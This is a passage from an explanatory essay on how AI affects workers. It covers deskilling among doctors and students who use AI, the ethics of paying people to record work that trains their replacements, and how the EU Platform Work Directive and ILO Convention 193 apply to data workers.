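The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have been more tired. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the result may reflect a change of habit that would reverse with practice.

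Even if the loss is real, it might be worth accepting, because AI helps on the days when it is available. A 2024 review of 44 randomised trials found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If the AI failed on one day in a hundred, a gain of 8 percentage points on the other 99 days would far outweigh a loss of 6 points on that one.

Doctors need their own skill to notice when the AI is wrong, which can happen on any day, but this calculation assumes they need it only when the AI is switched off. Berger and colleagues call it a paradox that giving people the final say over AI advice can make them worse at using it. In their confirmation tree, the first person decides before seeing the AI's answer, and this continued practice should protect the skill. However, they compared the accuracy of decisions and did not measure people's abilities over time.

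Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave almost a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm. A hospital could similarly set its software to show an answer only after junior doctors have given their own.

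### Training a replacement

Some people, such as the experts who scheduled meetings for Calendar.help, risk losing the job as well as the skill because their own work helps to automate it. Each person's consent may not be enough to make this ethical. Suppose a company offers 1,000 translators $500 each to record their work, and the recordings will let software replace all of them at a cost of $20,000 each. One translator's refusal makes almost no difference to the software, so each does better by taking the money. If all of them accept, each ends up $19,500 worse off than if the company had made no offer, even though each made a free and well-informed choice.

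Evidence about the people who do this training is scarce, but some researchers have measured losses in the occupations that AI can take over. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed occupations on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than comparable freelancers. Those figures cover only the first months after the release, when the technology was much weaker, and they don't show whether any of the freelancers had helped to train it.

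The standard reply is that new machines have always replaced some workers while making goods and services cheaper for everyone. A patient who gets an earlier diagnosis can benefit enormously from software that learned from doctors. This is a strong reason not to ban the training, but it doesn't show that a one-off fee is enough for the people who provide it, particularly if they bargain alone. In 2023, the American film actors' union won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica and to pay for its use. The translators could also bargain as a group for a share of the savings, if the law lets self-employed people do so.

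### Whom the law covers

Two new sets of rules address work organised by online platforms. EU countries had to write the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law by December 2, 2026. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention 193. Both cover online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, but they leave out many of the people in these cases.

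| Person | EU directive | ILO convention, where ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller in the EU, paid through a platform that manages workers automatically | Yes | Yes |
| The same kind of worker in Kenya or India | No | Yes |
| RentAHuman worker in Porto | Unclear | Unclear |
| Employee in an outsourcing company's office in Nairobi | No | Unclear |
| reCAPTCHA user or Community Notes volunteer | No | No |
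| Employee whose company records their screen | No | No |

The directive applies to paid work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Self-employed workers also gain some rights. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about their emotional state or private conversations, and a human must make any decision to close an account. If the platform refuses to pay, it must give written reasons and, in most cases, answer a request for review within two weeks.

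These rights would help a worker whose proof an AI agent had rejected, but RentAHuman may fall outside the directive. The directive covers a platform only if it organises the work as an essential part of its service and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The convention raises a similar question. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, writes that the record of the negotiations supports excluding simple job boards. RentAHuman does more than publish advertisements, since it also holds the payment in escrow. Even if the directive applied, its rules on openness wouldn't require anyone to tell the walker in Porto what the walk was for, because they concern the software that manages workers and not the purpose of each task.

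The convention is more useful to data workers outside Europe. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of work the convention covers. The convention also requires governments to protect the safety of self-employed workers, whereas the directive's safety rules protect only people who count as employees. Under the convention, workers may withdraw from a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their health. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks this should protect online workers from having to keep viewing harmful content.

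The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) is weaker on pay. It requires governments to guarantee at least the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but only to consider doing so for the self-employed. It does give both groups the right to bargain collectively, which would matter to the translators if they worked through a platform. A country can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it consults employers and workers and gives its reasons.

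Sama's former moderators worked for an ordinary employer, so their cases depend on existing Kenyan law. Such a company could also count as a platform or an intermediary under the convention, depending on how it organises the work. Volunteers and reCAPTCHA users fall outside both sets of rules because nobody pays them. Staff whose employer records their computer activity have to rely on employment and data protection law, which differs greatly between countries.

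Few of the new rights exist in practice so far. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the EU deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, though Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and those in countries that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, note that those countries risk fines.

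The convention passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, but it binds only countries that ratify it. The United States, home to Mercor and many of the other companies that buy this work, voted against it. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion document with detailed guidance.
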